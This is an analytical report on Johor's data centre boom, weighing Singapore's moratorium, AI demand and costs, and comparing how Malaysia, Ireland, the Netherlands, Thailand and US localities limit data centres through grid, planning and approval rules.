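Malaysia's data centre industry started around Kuala Lumpur, where the government promoted a district called Cyberjaya as a digital hub in the 1990s. The surrounding Klang Valley still has most of the country's data centres, but AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) describes them as mostly smaller than 10 MW. (AMRO is a regional body that monitors East Asian economies.) In 2021 Keppel, which has links to the Singapore government, built a 10 MW data centre in Johor, and other operators quickly followed, according to Lim, in *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*. One was GDS, through the arm that is now DayOne.

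Several consultancies now count Johor's capacity, each with its own definitions. The table draws on DC Byte's *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025) and on three counts from the Malaysian press. *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026* (Ong, 2026) gives JLL's figures, *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) gives Cushman & Wakefield's, and EdgeProp (2026) gives Knight Frank's.

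| Date | Operating (MW) | Under construction (MW) | Planned (MW) | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 397 | 206 | 876 committed, 2,302 at an early stage | DC Byte |
| April 2026 | 850 | 1,800 | 2,700 | JLL |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 | 602 | 2,486 | Cushman & Wakefield |
| July 2026 | 1,110 | Part of a pipeline of 8,542 | Part of the same pipeline | Knight Frank |

Analysts roughly agree on how much data centre capacity is operating in Johor but disagree widely on how much is coming. Cushman & Wakefield counts a project as under construction only when work has begun on the site and the operator has announced an opening date. JLL's figure for capacity under construction is three times as high. The 2026 totals for all capacity that has not yet opened range from 3,088 MW to 8,542 MW. In January 2025, DC Byte classed 61% of Johor's total as "early stage", meaning that the developers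 had not yet secured everything they needed to build.

More than four-fifths of Johor's current operating capacity opened after 2023. This holds whether the 2023 total was 94 MW, as Cushman & Wakefield now estimates, or 200 MW at the end of that year, as one of its analysts said. In 2025 alone, capacity rose from 400 MW to 897 MW, according to Humphreys (2026).

Malaysian officials tend to report data centre approvals by number and value rather than in megawatts. By July 2026 a federal task force had approved 27 data centres worth about RM226 billion (US$55 billion), 16 of them in Johor (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). The closest official measure of approved megawatts is the power that data centres have contracted from Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the national electricity company. This exceeded 7,000 MW across peninsular Malaysia by December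 2025 (Free Malaysia Today, 2025, *Tarif air tak akan naik semata-mata untuk tampung pusat data*).

### Power declared and power used

Malaysia's data centres drew 603 MW in June 2025, only 47% of the 1,276 MW they had declared as their maximum demand, a deputy minister told parliament (EdgeProp, 2025). These figures cover the whole country, though Lim applies them to Johor alone.

Speculation explains part of the gap. The Energy Commission, Malaysia's electricity regulator, concluded that some applications were probably speculative after looking at how many customers the applicants had signed up and how much electricity they used. But much of the capacity had only just opened, and customers can take months or years to fill a new hall with servers.

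The load has grown quickly since then. Data centres used 710 MW in 2025, up from 405 MW in 2024, according to a government report covered in CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027* (2026). They consumed 10,544 gigawatt-hours, or 7% of the country's electricity, according to a later parliamentary reply covered in *Data Centre Electricity Demand In Malaysia Projected To Surge To 31%* (Lowyat.NET). Spread over a year, that averages about 1,200 MW, twice the load of June 2025.

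Rentable space is also scarce. In 2024 some developers were building without tenants, and a Colliers analyst told Lim, in *Johor's data centre boom*, that there might be an oversupply. Two years later, only 0.7% of Johor's rentable capacity was vacant, even though more than 212 MW had opened in six months.

### Why companies chose Johor

Land and construction were almost certainly cheaper in Johor than in Singapore before 2019, when Singapore was approving around 200 MW of data centre capacity a year and Johor was building almost none. Low costs alone therefore cannot explain why Johor's boom started when it did.

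Several companies had committed to Johor before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the rush for AI capacity. Keppel opened its building there in 2021. DayOne has invested more than RM14 billion in Malaysia since 2022 and calls Johor its entry point to the country, according to The Business Times' *DayOne sets up Johor training hub, expands KL shared services centre*. iTnews Asia reported that Yondr, a Dutch operator, announced a 200 MW site in Johor while Singapore was still reopening to new data centres.

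Asher Ling of Princeton Digital Group, a Singapore operator that opened 60 MW in Johor in July 2024, said that Singapore's moratorium and the surge in AI had both driven the company's rapid construction there. Moody's, a credit rating agency, said that Malaysia was benefiting directly from the moratorium, according to The Star's *Moody's Ratings* (2024). These statements are weak evidence by themselves, since anyone selling space in Johor benefits from the claim that customers cannot get into Singapore.

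The early customers are better evidence. Johor's first 200 MW went mostly to ByteDance and to Sea Group, a Singapore internet company. Both serve users across Southeast Asia, and operators had served much of that region from Singapore. ByteDance and GDS also won capacity in Singapore's 2023 tender, so they still wanted to be in Singapore while building in Johor. The Singapore government encouraged companies to use both places. EDB's "SG+" strategy pairs a base in Singapore with sites in Johor or on the Indonesian island of Batam, according to DC Byte's *Singapore's Spillover Markets*.

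Cost still matters to companies that have a choice. Construction averaged US$8.53 million per megawatt in Malaysia in 2023–24 and US$11.23 million in Singapore, so a 50 MW building would cost US$135 million less in Malaysia. Lim puts electricity at 13 to 17 Singapore cents per kilowatt-hour in Johor and 30 cents in Singapore. The Singapore figure looks like a household rate, and large users usually pay less. Even a gap of 5 cents would save S$15 million a year for a data centre with 50 MW of IT capacity, running at half load with a PUE of 1.4. Johor also has plenty of land. Sedenak Tech Park, one of its four large data centre parks, covers about 300 hectares, 15 times the area of the park that Singapore plans on Jurong Island.

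Malaysia raised electricity bills for data centres by 10–14% in July 2025, according to AMRO. Capacity under construction in Johor still rose from 315 MW to 602 MW in the first half of 2026. A credit analyst quoted by EdgeProp said Johor remained much cheaper than Singapore, but that cost was not the main reason companies chose a location.

Chinese companies had begun to look abroad for data centre capacity before the pause. Lim traces this to the US–China trade war of 2018, and AMRO describes Malaysia as a neutral place where companies from both countries can invest. DayOne and Bridge Data Centres together hold at least 58% of Johor's operating capacity. Bridge merged with a Chinese operator in 2019 and now has an American owner. ByteDance is the largest customer of the Chinese operators in Johor. Lenders are still willing to back these operators, and DayOne has raised RM30 billion for its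 Johor sites (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

AI is a better explanation for the scale of Johor's planned data centres than for the capacity already running. Most of Johor's committed capacity is for storage and social media, according to Lim, and AI work is still arriving.

### Johor beside the Klang Valley, Batam and Thailand

Comparing Johor with the Klang Valley gives a rough check on these explanations. Both have the same national government, tax incentives and access to Chinese and American investors. At the end of 2024, the Klang Valley had 107 MW in 37 data centres, while Johor had 397 MW in 12. The obvious difference is that Johor is next to Singapore, with its submarine cables and engineers. That location would have been an advantage even without the pause, but it had attracted very little data centre capacity before 2020.

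Batam is also close to Singapore but has drawn much less demand than Johor, so the pause alone does not explain where companies went. Batam's Nongsa Digital Park had seven operating data centres in late 2025 and 12 more on the way, though other counts are higher. Lim puts the combined capacity of Singapore, Johor and Batam at just over 2,000 MW. Singapore and Johor account for nearly all of it, so Batam probably has some tens of megawatts. One operator bought land in both Johor and Batam during the pause and built in Johor first because approvals there were quicker.

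Thailand had 859 MW under construction in mid-2026, more than Johor, though it is too far away to act as an extension of Singapore. Demand for AI and cloud computing would therefore have brought large data centres to Southeast Asia even if Singapore had never restricted them. However, some of Thailand's growth may be overflow, since Cushman & Wakefield thinks tighter policies elsewhere have pushed demand to Thailand and Indonesia.

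Estimates of the capacity that Singapore's restrictions kept out range from 200 MW to nearly 800 MW. If all of that had gone to Johor, it would account for between 18% and 72% of the 1,110 MW now operating there. Some of it went elsewhere, which lowers the share, but AI would have brought more applications to Singapore after 2022, which raises it.

Singapore's pause on new data centres cannot account for most of Johor's pipeline. Cushman & Wakefield puts Johor's total capacity at 4,198 MW, including sites that are operating, under construction and planned. At a PUE of 1.25, that capacity would draw up to 5.2 GW, about 60% of Singapore's peak demand, and no plausible Singapore policy would have accommodated it. Most likely, the pause determined where the first few hundred megawatts went and brought Singapore's established operators to Johor. Data centres tend to cluster, so suppliers and connections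 were already in place when later demand came from AI and Chinese companies.

### What a proper comparison would need

A better estimate would compare data centre investment in Johor with investment in similar places for several years before and after 2019. Those places would need to have faced the same AI boom and Chinese demand, but be too far from Singapore to take its customers. Even then, chance would be hard to rule out because Johor is only one place, and it had so few data centres in 2019 that there is hardly any earlier trend to project forward. The most direct evidence would be a list of the companies that asked JTC for land during the pause or lost in the two tenders, with the sites where they built instead. Singapore's agencies presumably know most of these companies.

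The closest study examines a different policy, the joint special economic zone in Johor that Malaysia and Singapore announced in October 2023 and established in January 2025, with tax breaks and simpler procedures for investors. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Assessing Investment Dynamics of the Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone*, compared foreign investment in Malaysia's 16 states and federal territories before and after the announcement, according to their distance from the city of Johor Bahru. Investment rose more in the states closer to the city. The increase in Johor exceeded that in the most distant group by 2.60 log points. This is nominally about a thirteenfold difference, but the conversion is rough because many quarters had no investment.

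The study cannot measure the effect of the pause, because its sample starts in January 2022, when the pause was almost over. But it found that high-tech services, which should include data centres, were already growing faster near Johor before October 2023. Data processing and hosting made up 55% of the value of foreign projects in Johor during that period. The zone therefore did not start the data centre boom, though it may have contributed to it.

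The study may also understate the growth of data centres since then. The database classifies half of the value recorded in Johor from January 2025 to June 2026 as management training. But Liu and Ma note that the five largest Johor projects since the announcement were all data centres, which is consistent with the recorded totals only if the training entry is one of them. If so, a very large data centre is missing from the high-tech services category.

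A Reuters report, carried as Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), credits Singapore's moratorium with bringing Johor US$35 billion. Liu and Ma's database casts doubt on this widely repeated figure, since it shows about US$28 billion of foreign projects in Johor across all industries from 2021 to June 2026. Announced totals can include domestic money and projects that never go ahead, so the two figures may measure different things. Neither figure separates the effect of the moratorium from that of AI. The database goes back to 2004, so a researcher could repeat the test around 2019.

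### The same servers on two grids

A data centre that moves from Singapore to Johor draws its power from a dirtier grid. Singapore generates almost all its electricity from gas, while peninsular Malaysia also burns a lot of coal. In 2022, official average grid emissions were roughly 0.42 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in Singapore and 0.77 in peninsular Malaysia. Both figures have probably changed since, so the comparison below is approximate.

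Suppose a data centre with 50 MW of IT load runs half full. In Singapore it would have to meet the tender's PUE limit of 1.25. For Johor, the example uses a PUE of 1.44, the group average that ST Telemedia Global Data Centres states (The Independent Singapore, *STT GDC secures US$1.37 billion green financing for Johor data centre campus*). The company is building a 166 MW campus in Johor.

| | Singapore | Johor |
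|---|---|---|
| Average IT load | 25 MW | 25 MW |
| PUE | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| Electricity a year | 274,000 MWh | 315,000 MWh |
| Grid emissions per MWh | 0.42 tonnes | 0.77 tonnes |
| Emissions a year | 115,000 tonnes | 243,000 tonnes |

The Johor site emits about twice as much as the Singapore site. Most of the gap comes from the grid, since Johor's emissions would still be 1.8 times as high if both sites had a PUE of 1.44. If 200 to 800 MW of demand moved from Singapore to Johor, the two countries' combined emissions would rise by roughly 0.5 to 2 million tonnes a year, none of which would count towards Singapore's national total.

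Grid averages may exaggerate the difference in emissions, which depends on which power stations run harder to meet the new load. If those are gas plants in both places, emissions differ only because of PUE, and Johor's are about 15% higher. Malaysia plans to add 9 GW of gas plants by 2032. Until new ones open, it will rely on its existing plants, some of which burn coal.

An operator can also buy its own clean power. In the example, the Johor site would need to get 53% of its electricity from zero-carbon sources to match a Singapore site that ran on ordinary grid power. To match one that met the second tender's requirement that half its power be low-carbon, it would need 76%. Large purchases are possible in Malaysia because companies can contract directly with solar developers. DayOne (2026) announced contracts for about 1.5 GW of solar panels with 2.2 gigawatt-hours of batteries. If the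 panels produce 15% of their maximum output on average, they would generate as much electricity in a year as about 310 MW of IT equipment would use running at half capacity, though much of the power would come at midday.

Whether moving data centres raises or lowers emissions depends on the two places involved. In the global model in *Moving bits instead of watts*, letting companies build wherever power is available cuts emissions from new data centres by 37.9%, but the part of that shift from Europe to North Africa adds 16.8 million tonnes a year. Based on average grid figures, moving from Singapore to Johor also raises emissions.

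### Malaysia starts to select

Malaysia at first competed for data centres by offering faster electricity connections and tax relief. TNB opened a fast track for data centre connections in 2023, and new digital infrastructure companies could get a tax allowance of up to 100% of their capital spending. Within about a year, both Johor and the federal government had begun to screen projects.

| Date | Measure | Government |
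|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Committee vets projects before they can seek planning permission | Johor |
| November 2024 | Planning guidelines on zoning and buffers near homes, mainly for sites above 1 MW | Federal |
| December 2024 | Guidelines on energy, carbon and water efficiency | Federal |
| 2025 | Data Centre Task Force screens new projects and expansions | Federal |
| July 2025 | Higher electricity charges; national data centre framework | Federal |
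| September 2025 | Technical conditions for water supply | Federal |
| Late 2025 | Ban on two very water-intensive categories of data centre | Johor |
| February 2026 | Prime minister confirms limits on data centres unrelated to AI | Federal |

Johor's committee brings together 20 state and federal agencies. It examines each project's water and power needs, cooling efficiency and green technology, and only projects that pass can apply to local authorities for planning permission, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output*. Johor thus refuses projects early, as Singapore did by offering no land. The committee rejected about 30% of applications between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably, according to AMRO. In The Straits Times' *Johor won't sacrifice people's well-being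 for data centre investments* (2026), the state's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, points out that Johor acted a year before the federal task force existed.

The task force also requires at least 30% local content in each new data centre. Malaysia imports most of the equipment, and AMRO estimates that only about 30% of the value added by building a data centre stays in the country.

Singapore's national government controls land, water and power, whereas in Malaysia the states decide on water and the federal government oversees electricity. Johari Abdul Ghani, the federal trade minister, complained in October 2026 that some states were so keen on data centres that they promised water without working out how much they had. In late 2025 the federal government planned to create a single licensing authority for data centres.

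### Choosing data centres by what they do

Unlike Singapore's rules, Malaysia's limit on data centres unrelated to AI selects projects by the work that their machines will do. Free Malaysia Today's *National grids can still supply enough power for data centres, says PM* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament in February 2026 that the government had limited new centres of this kind for the past couple of years because of their water and electricity use. pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* instead reports that the limits would last for almost two years, and that projects helping to develop AI would win approval more easily.

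The reports of Anwar's answer do not define an AI data centre, and the rule would be hard to enforce. Accelerators can do many kinds of work, tenants change, and an operator that rents out halls may not know its customers when it applies. If the government applied the rule strictly, it would also have excluded much of what Johor had already committed to build, because much of that is for storage and social media. Favouring AI increases the load that each approved building puts on the grid, because AI halls use more electricity than ordinary ones.

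### Water and the first protests

The authorities approved 21.3 million litres of water a day for Johor's 19 operating data centres, 29% of the 73.1 million requested. The approved amount is 1.05% of the state's treated water. Officials gave these figures in November 2026, while drought was lowering water levels at six of Johor's dams, and said none of the six supplied data centres.

The water requests may have been as inflated as the declarations of power demand. AMRO estimates that 100 MW of data centres need about 4.2 million litres a day, so Johor's 1,110 MW would need about 47 million. Operators can also use treated wastewater, which already supplies 12 million litres a day to cool data centres in the state, according to Berita Harian's *Kerajaan M'sia perkukuh kapasiti sumber air Johor sokong pertumbuhan pusat data*. But water demand would grow with the pipeline, and at AMRO's rate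 the full 4,198 MW would need about 176 million litres a day, nearly 9% of Johor's current water output.

Johor has also put off some development until 2027 for lack of water. When an MP asked how much investment this had cost, the trade ministry replied that, as of January 2026, no project had been deferred or was at risk of deferral (Malay Mail, *Malaysia sees no data centre delays despite Johor's water‑supply pause, says Miti*, 2026). The ministry is responsible for attracting investors, and its answer may count only projects that already had approval.

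Residents had other complaints. In February 2026 about 50 people protested outside a data centre that the Chinese company ZDATA was building in Gelang Patah, less than a kilometre from the nearest homes. It was the first protest of its kind in Malaysia. The protesters objected to construction dust and feared for their water supply, and some said the water pressure had already dropped. ZDATA denied causing the water problems. The company designed the 300 MW complex to use only reclaimed water for cooling, and in March it announced a top rating under a Malaysian green building scheme (Kamel, 2026, *ZDATA's RM8 Billion Johor AI Data Centre Earns Malaysia's First GreenRE Platinum*). Neither the cooling design nor the rating would have dealt with the dust or the loss of the hills behind people's houses, which one resident said were the reason for buying there.

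### Making large users pay

Electricity is the harder constraint. Data centres used an average of 7% of Malaysia's electricity in 2026 and a record 9.3% in August, when hot weather made cooling systems work harder (The Straits Times, *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar*, 2026). Officials expect no new gas plants before the end of 2027. The energy ministry projects that data centres' share will reach 31% in 2035, and Wood Mackenzie forecasts that it could be about 40% in Johor by then (Hsiao, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*, 2026).

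The ministry's projections are hard to reconcile. It expects data centres to use 73,274 gigawatt-hours in 2035, an average of 8.4 GW, but it has also forecast demand of 12.9 GW as early as 2030. The larger figure probably reflects the maximum that operators could ask for. If the government built power stations to match it and the data centres ran half empty, other customers could pay for idle plants.

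Malaysia's pricing rules are meant to move that risk to the operators. Operators pay for the grid upgrades they need, and since July 2025 those on the highest-voltage connections have had their own tariff. According to Malaysiakini's Chinese edition, Johari said in October 2026 that an operator that applies for 200 MW and uses 100 MW must still pay for the other 100 MW, or the government will not let it operate. Lim describes a milder rule, under which operators must use at least 85% of their declared power in the first four years and pay S$2.74 for each kilowatt of shortfall. An operator that declared 200 MW and used 100 MW would owe about S$190,000 each time the charge applied, which is small for a project that costs billions.

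By October 2026 the energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, was considering a wider "user pays" scheme that would charge all large electricity consumers more, to protect households from rising bills. The government had not yet announced the rates, the starting date or how large a customer would have to be to pay them.

Higher charges and slower approvals could push demand elsewhere, as Singapore's pause did. Cushman & Wakefield expects Johor's tighter standards to slow approvals but improve the projects that are approved. Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property firm Savills, told Reuters that enquiries about Thailand, where developers are building larger campuses, were already increasing.

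## Grid, planning and approval limits in other countries

Singapore could stop data centres by declining to lease land, but governments that own less land have to use other controls. Ireland limited grid connections, Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality suspended planning consent, and Thailand froze projects nationwide while it wrote its first rules. In the United States, most restrictions come from states and local councils. China has tried to move data centres rather than limit them.

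### Grid connections: Ireland

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, according to the Central Statistics Office. Most of them are around Dublin, where the grid was running short of capacity. On 23 November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), issued a direction to the grid operators, EirGrid and ESB Networks. The direction needed no new law and had no end date.

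The direction required the companies, when judging an application, to consider whether the site was in a constrained part of the grid, whether the applicant could supply as much power as it used from its own generators or batteries, and whether it would cut its consumption when asked. According to the law firm William Fry in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, the companies could make an offer only if the connection was consistent with the needs of the electricity system.

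The Irish government told parliament in March 2024 that the rules were not a moratorium (Oireachtas, 2024), but developers saw little difference. William Fry calls them a "de facto" moratorium, and the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, citing DC Byte, reports that only one larger project went ahead under them (*Irsko se po čtyřleté pauze znovu otevírá pro výstavbu datových center*).

Companies that already had a connection contract kept it, and that exemption turned out to matter more than the direction for several years.

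| Year | Data centres' electricity use (GWh) | Growth on the year before | Share of metered electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Consumption rose by 91% in the four years after the direction, the same increase as in Singapore between 2020 and 2024. Growth did not slow until 2023, and the direction may not be the only reason it did.

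Capacity grew much less than consumption. In mid-2021 Ireland had about 900 MW of data centres and another 255 MW under construction, a total of 1,155 MW, according to the trade magazine Capacity. In mid-2025 Dublin had about 1,150 MW in operation, according to Mondaq's *Ireland's Data Centre Connections*. The Dublin figure leaves out sites elsewhere in Ireland, so the match is partly coincidence. Still, the figures suggest that most of the capacity that opened after the regulator's direction was already under construction when it was issued.

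The rest of the growth came from data centres using more of their capacity. They drew an average of 458 MW in 2021, about half of operating capacity. By 2025 they drew an average of 875 MW, about three-quarters of Dublin's capacity. Both averages include cooling, and the three-quarters share is a little high because it compares national consumption with capacity in Dublin alone. A limit on new connections does not stop companies from drawing power they have contracted but not yet used.

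Counting only demand already under contract, EirGrid projects that data centres will use 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of Ireland's electricity, according to CRU. This may be too high, since the same forecast put 2025 use at 9.4 TWh and the statistics office measured 7.7 TWh, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same things.

### Ireland's terms for reopening

Ireland's regulator replaced the direction on 12 December 2025 with a policy that sets terms for new connections but does not limit the total. Applications made before that date stay under the earlier rules. Irish rules measure a site by the power it can import from the grid, in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data centre, 1 MVA is close to 1 MW. Import capacity includes power for cooling, unlike Singapore's critical IT load, so a 10 MVA site with a PUE of 1.25 can run about 8 MW of computing equipment.

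Sites below 1 MVA are outside the policy, and the terms are hardest from 10 MVA upwards, which covers nearly every large commercial data centre. A site of that size must:

- bring new generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can cover its full import capacity
- connect and meter that plant separately, and sell its power in the wholesale market
- wait for the plant before increasing its own demand
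- match at least 80% of its annual consumption with new renewable projects in Ireland, within six years

The network companies also have to judge each location separately, instead of treating the whole Dublin region alike.

Suppose a developer asks for 100 MVA and expects to draw 70 MW on average. The developer needs at least 100 MW of dependable plant, such as gas turbines or batteries. The data centre would use about 613 GWh a year. Generating 80% of that, or 490 GWh, from wind would take about 190 MW of turbines if they produce 30% of their maximum output on average. The developer therefore has to pay for, or contract, nearly 300 MW of power plant to open a 100 MW data centre.

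Singapore's second tender asked for half the power from low-carbon sources, a lower share than Ireland requires, but an Irish developer has wind and land available and can take six years to comply. The Irish terms also give the grid access to plant it lacked, which other customers can use when the data centre isn't using it.

The policy's weak point is that it lets the plant burn gas. Three environmental groups challenged it in the High Court on this ground, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026). The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026) reports that the regulator's lawyers said its main job is to protect security of supply and that it had not breached climate law. The court heard the case in November 2026 and reserved judgment. If the groups win, Ireland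 may lose the rules that ended its freeze.

How much capacity gets built depends largely on how many developers accept the terms. Irish government policy could accommodate up to 5.8 GW of additional data centres by 2040, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre electricity demand could exceed power usage of entire country* (2026). A working paper co-written by Hannah Daly, an energy professor at University College Cork, notes that this figure came from asking the industry about its plans and is not a forecast. Speculative applications in Malaysia and Britain are a good reason to treat it as an upper limit.

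Developers also need other permissions besides a grid connection. In 2024, Ireland's planning board approved a 200 MW data centre near Ennis, in the west of the country. Opponents challenged the decision in court until October 2026, when the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026). The network company still had to process the grid application.

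### Planning consent: Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer

On 11 July 2019 the council of Haarlemmermeer, the municipality that contains Schiphol airport, declared that it was preparing a new zoning plan for its whole territory. Dutch law calls this a preparatory decision. Its purpose was to put new data centres on hold until the council had a policy, according to Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019). The decision took effect the next day and lasted a year. Amsterdam made the same declaration.

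Because the pause took effect immediately, developers could not rush in applications while the council wrote its plan. Singapore's pause had the same advantage, but the Dutch councils published the text of theirs.

According to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers*, the halt did not affect permits already granted or pending, and the councils would still consider new projects that supplied waste heat to others and met other efficiency conditions. The halt also did not apply to Almere, Haarlem, Diemen or other towns in the same metropolitan area. The association represents operators and had reason to reassure investors, but which towns were exempt is a matter of fact.

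When the halt ended, Haarlemmermeer changed its planning rules to limit new data centres to grid connections totalling 550 MVA, according to the official notice in Gemeenteblad (2020). The total can exceed this only if an operator permanently closes an older data centre to make up the difference. The municipality also requires written advice from the grid company before a new data centre opens. Operators had expected a higher limit. The Dutch Data Center Association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* described a proposal for 750 MVA by 2030 on four campuses, though that figure may have been calculated differently.

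At a PUE of 1.25, 550 MVA would support about 440 MW of computing equipment, compared with the 280 MW released in Singapore's two tenders. Right after a "moratorium", a single Dutch municipality planned for more new capacity in a decade than Singapore has awarded by tender since 2019. Amsterdam later drafted its own plan with a maximum of 670 MVA, according to *Challenges in the Dutch data center market* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

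Amsterdam was still Europe's third-largest data centre market nearly five years after its moratorium, although Paris was about to overtake it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium*. The moratorium may have helped Paris catch up, but a one-year suspension with generous exemptions is unlikely to have done much by itself. The shortage of grid capacity that prompted the suspension has lasted far longer.

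### The Dutch national limit on very large sites

The Dutch national government acted later, after a plan for a Facebook data centre in Zeewolde, Flevoland, caused a national dispute and collapsed. In 2022 it barred new hyperscale data centres, very large sites that serve a single company, from most of the country. The rule is aimed at sites of roughly 10 hectares and 70 MW or more. Two areas in the north, where Google and Microsoft already had buildings, stayed open to new hyperscale sites. Reports disagree about whether land around Schiphol also stayed open.

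The rule exempts hyperscale sites that already existed or had permission, which left room for substantial growth. In March 2026, seven hyperscale data centres were under construction, four of them in Haarlemmermeer, while only three were in use nationwide, according to Techzine's *Seven new hyperscale data centers to be built in the Netherlands*. Members of parliament had just passed a motion to stop such construction, but it came too late for those seven. A minister still had to decide on four more.

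One of the new sites shows how a size threshold can fail. The British developer Pure DC is building a data centre in Amsterdam's western port, with three 85-metre towers and Microsoft as the only tenant. Its application split the project into three data centres, and the province of North Holland permitted each one separately. According to Techzine's *Microsoft huurt nieuw Amsterdams hyperscale datacenter*, the province told its elected members that none of the three met the legal definition of a hyperscale site, but later accepted that they could be seen as a single data centre. However, the first plans dated from 2016, six years before the limit.

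Singapore's 3 MW threshold is harder to avoid this way, but IMDA would still be wise to say how it will treat three neighbouring buildings with different owners but the same customer.

The Dutch controls have not freed much electricity for other users. Amsterdam's grid company, Liander, had 591 customers waiting for a new or larger connection. The city expected shortages for at least ten more years, which threatened to delay 30,000 homes. Six new data centres, including Microsoft's, would double data centres' electricity use in the city. A city alderman defended them as "proper governance", meaning that the city should honour its existing agreements.

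Part of the problem is that the national limit and North Holland's provincial strategy both steer new data centres towards places that already have many. Stijn Grove, the director of the Dutch Data Center Association, thinks this adds load where the grid is weakest, according to IO+'s *Experts warn* (2025). His members would like more freedom to build elsewhere, but the criticism is fair. Planners group data centres to keep them off other land, and sites chosen for that reason may not suit the grid.

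The Dutch government has started to look beyond planning. In October 2026 it asked for stricter European rules on data centres' energy and water use and clearer information about the load they put on the grid (Hartholt, 2026, *Kabinet wil strengere Europese regels voor datacenters*).

### National approval: Thailand's freeze

Thailand had no law specific to data centres before 2026. A developer applied separately to the electricity company, the water authority and the local building office, and no one had complete information about the project. Some data centres had registered as warehouses. One was built next to a hospital in Bangkok under a warehouse permit, and residents' complaints helped make the industry a national issue.

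A regulation from Thailand's Prime Minister's Office created a policy committee on 14 August 2026, chaired by the finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas. At its first meeting, on 4 September, the committee froze 166 data centre projects. Of these, 49 were under construction and 117 were waiting for permission, according to The Nation's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026). The 35 data centres already operating continued to operate.

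Thailand's government could only ask the operators of 49 data centres to stop building, although news reports described the freeze as a suspension of construction. "We don't have the power to suspend the construction of the 49 data centers," said Danucha Pichayanan, the head of the state planning agency, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts*. The government had more control over projects that had not broken ground, and the interior ministry told the electricity and water utilities to hold back supply from them, according to Mayer Brown's *Thailand Overhauls Its Data Center Regulatory Framework* (2026). In practice, Thailand enforced its national approval requirement by refusing connections.

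Thailand's committee gave itself a month to write standards but took nearly two, finishing on 27 October. The Cabinet approved the framework on 10 November. It sorts data centres into seven levels by total power use, starts oversight at 0.5 MW, and requires projects of 20 MW or more to be in industrial areas. The proposed standards include a noise limit of 70 decibels at the site boundary and a cap of 1–2°C on how much a data centre may warm its surroundings, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand sets noise, water use limits for data centres*. Operators would at least have to bill their customers in Thailand, a modest version of the economic commitments Singapore asks for.

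In Thailand, data centre projects that had construction permits or investment incentives before 14 August can proceed through a new one-stop service and have a year to meet environmental standards. A new screening committee will judge later applicants and may ask them to pitch their projects, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins in *Thailand's Cabinet Approves New Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026).

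By 4 December 2026, no formal order had lifted the freeze. Mayer Brown expects projects to resume one by one as they win approval, the first perhaps in December. Agencies need about a year to turn the policy into binding rules. The freeze is too recent to have a measurable effect on capacity.

Thailand has probably done more about speculation than Ireland or the Netherlands. More than 110 applicants had asked for over 30,000 MW, and Ekniti said only a quarter or fewer had genuine investment plans. Even a quarter of that capacity would be about 7,500 MW, nearly nine times the 859 MW that Cushman & Wakefield counted as under construction in mid-2026.

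Since July 2026, large data centres in Thailand have had to give a bank guarantee of 4.5 million baht (US$134,000) for each megawatt they reserve. They get half back when their use reaches 50% of the proposed capacity and the rest at 70%, according to The Nation's *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI demand grows*. A 200 MW project would tie up about US$27 million, which is under 2% of what the building would cost at Malaysian prices, so a serious developer can afford it. Someone who wants to reserve power and resell it has more to lose, especially because the provincial electricity company now also requires a large customer's original shareholders to keep more than half the shares for the first three years of use. Singapore's Act, by contrast, lets a licensee's owners sell their whole stake and tell IMDA afterwards.

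### Spain and Australia

When Singapore's parliament passed its Act, The Straits Times reported that Spain and Australia were also working on data centre legislation in 2026. Neither bill had limited any capacity by then. If they resemble recent rules elsewhere, they may put conditions on new sites rather than stop them.

### States and councils in the United States

American restrictions are hard to tally because no national body approves data centres. Cities and counties control zoning, while states regulate electricity companies and can, to varying degrees, overrule or constrain local governments.

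The city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban on new data centre applications in August 2025, after residents objected to a large project near the city's drinking-water wells. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, lets customers of 75 MW or more connect to the grid, but they must disclose duplicate requests for power, and newly connected ones must cut their use in a grid emergency.

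Other attempts to restrict data centres failed. Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In Arizona, the Tucson city council voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the site of Project Blue, a proposed campus. Annexation would have given the campus city water. The developer continued the project on the same land under county rules, with a cooling design that needed much less water.

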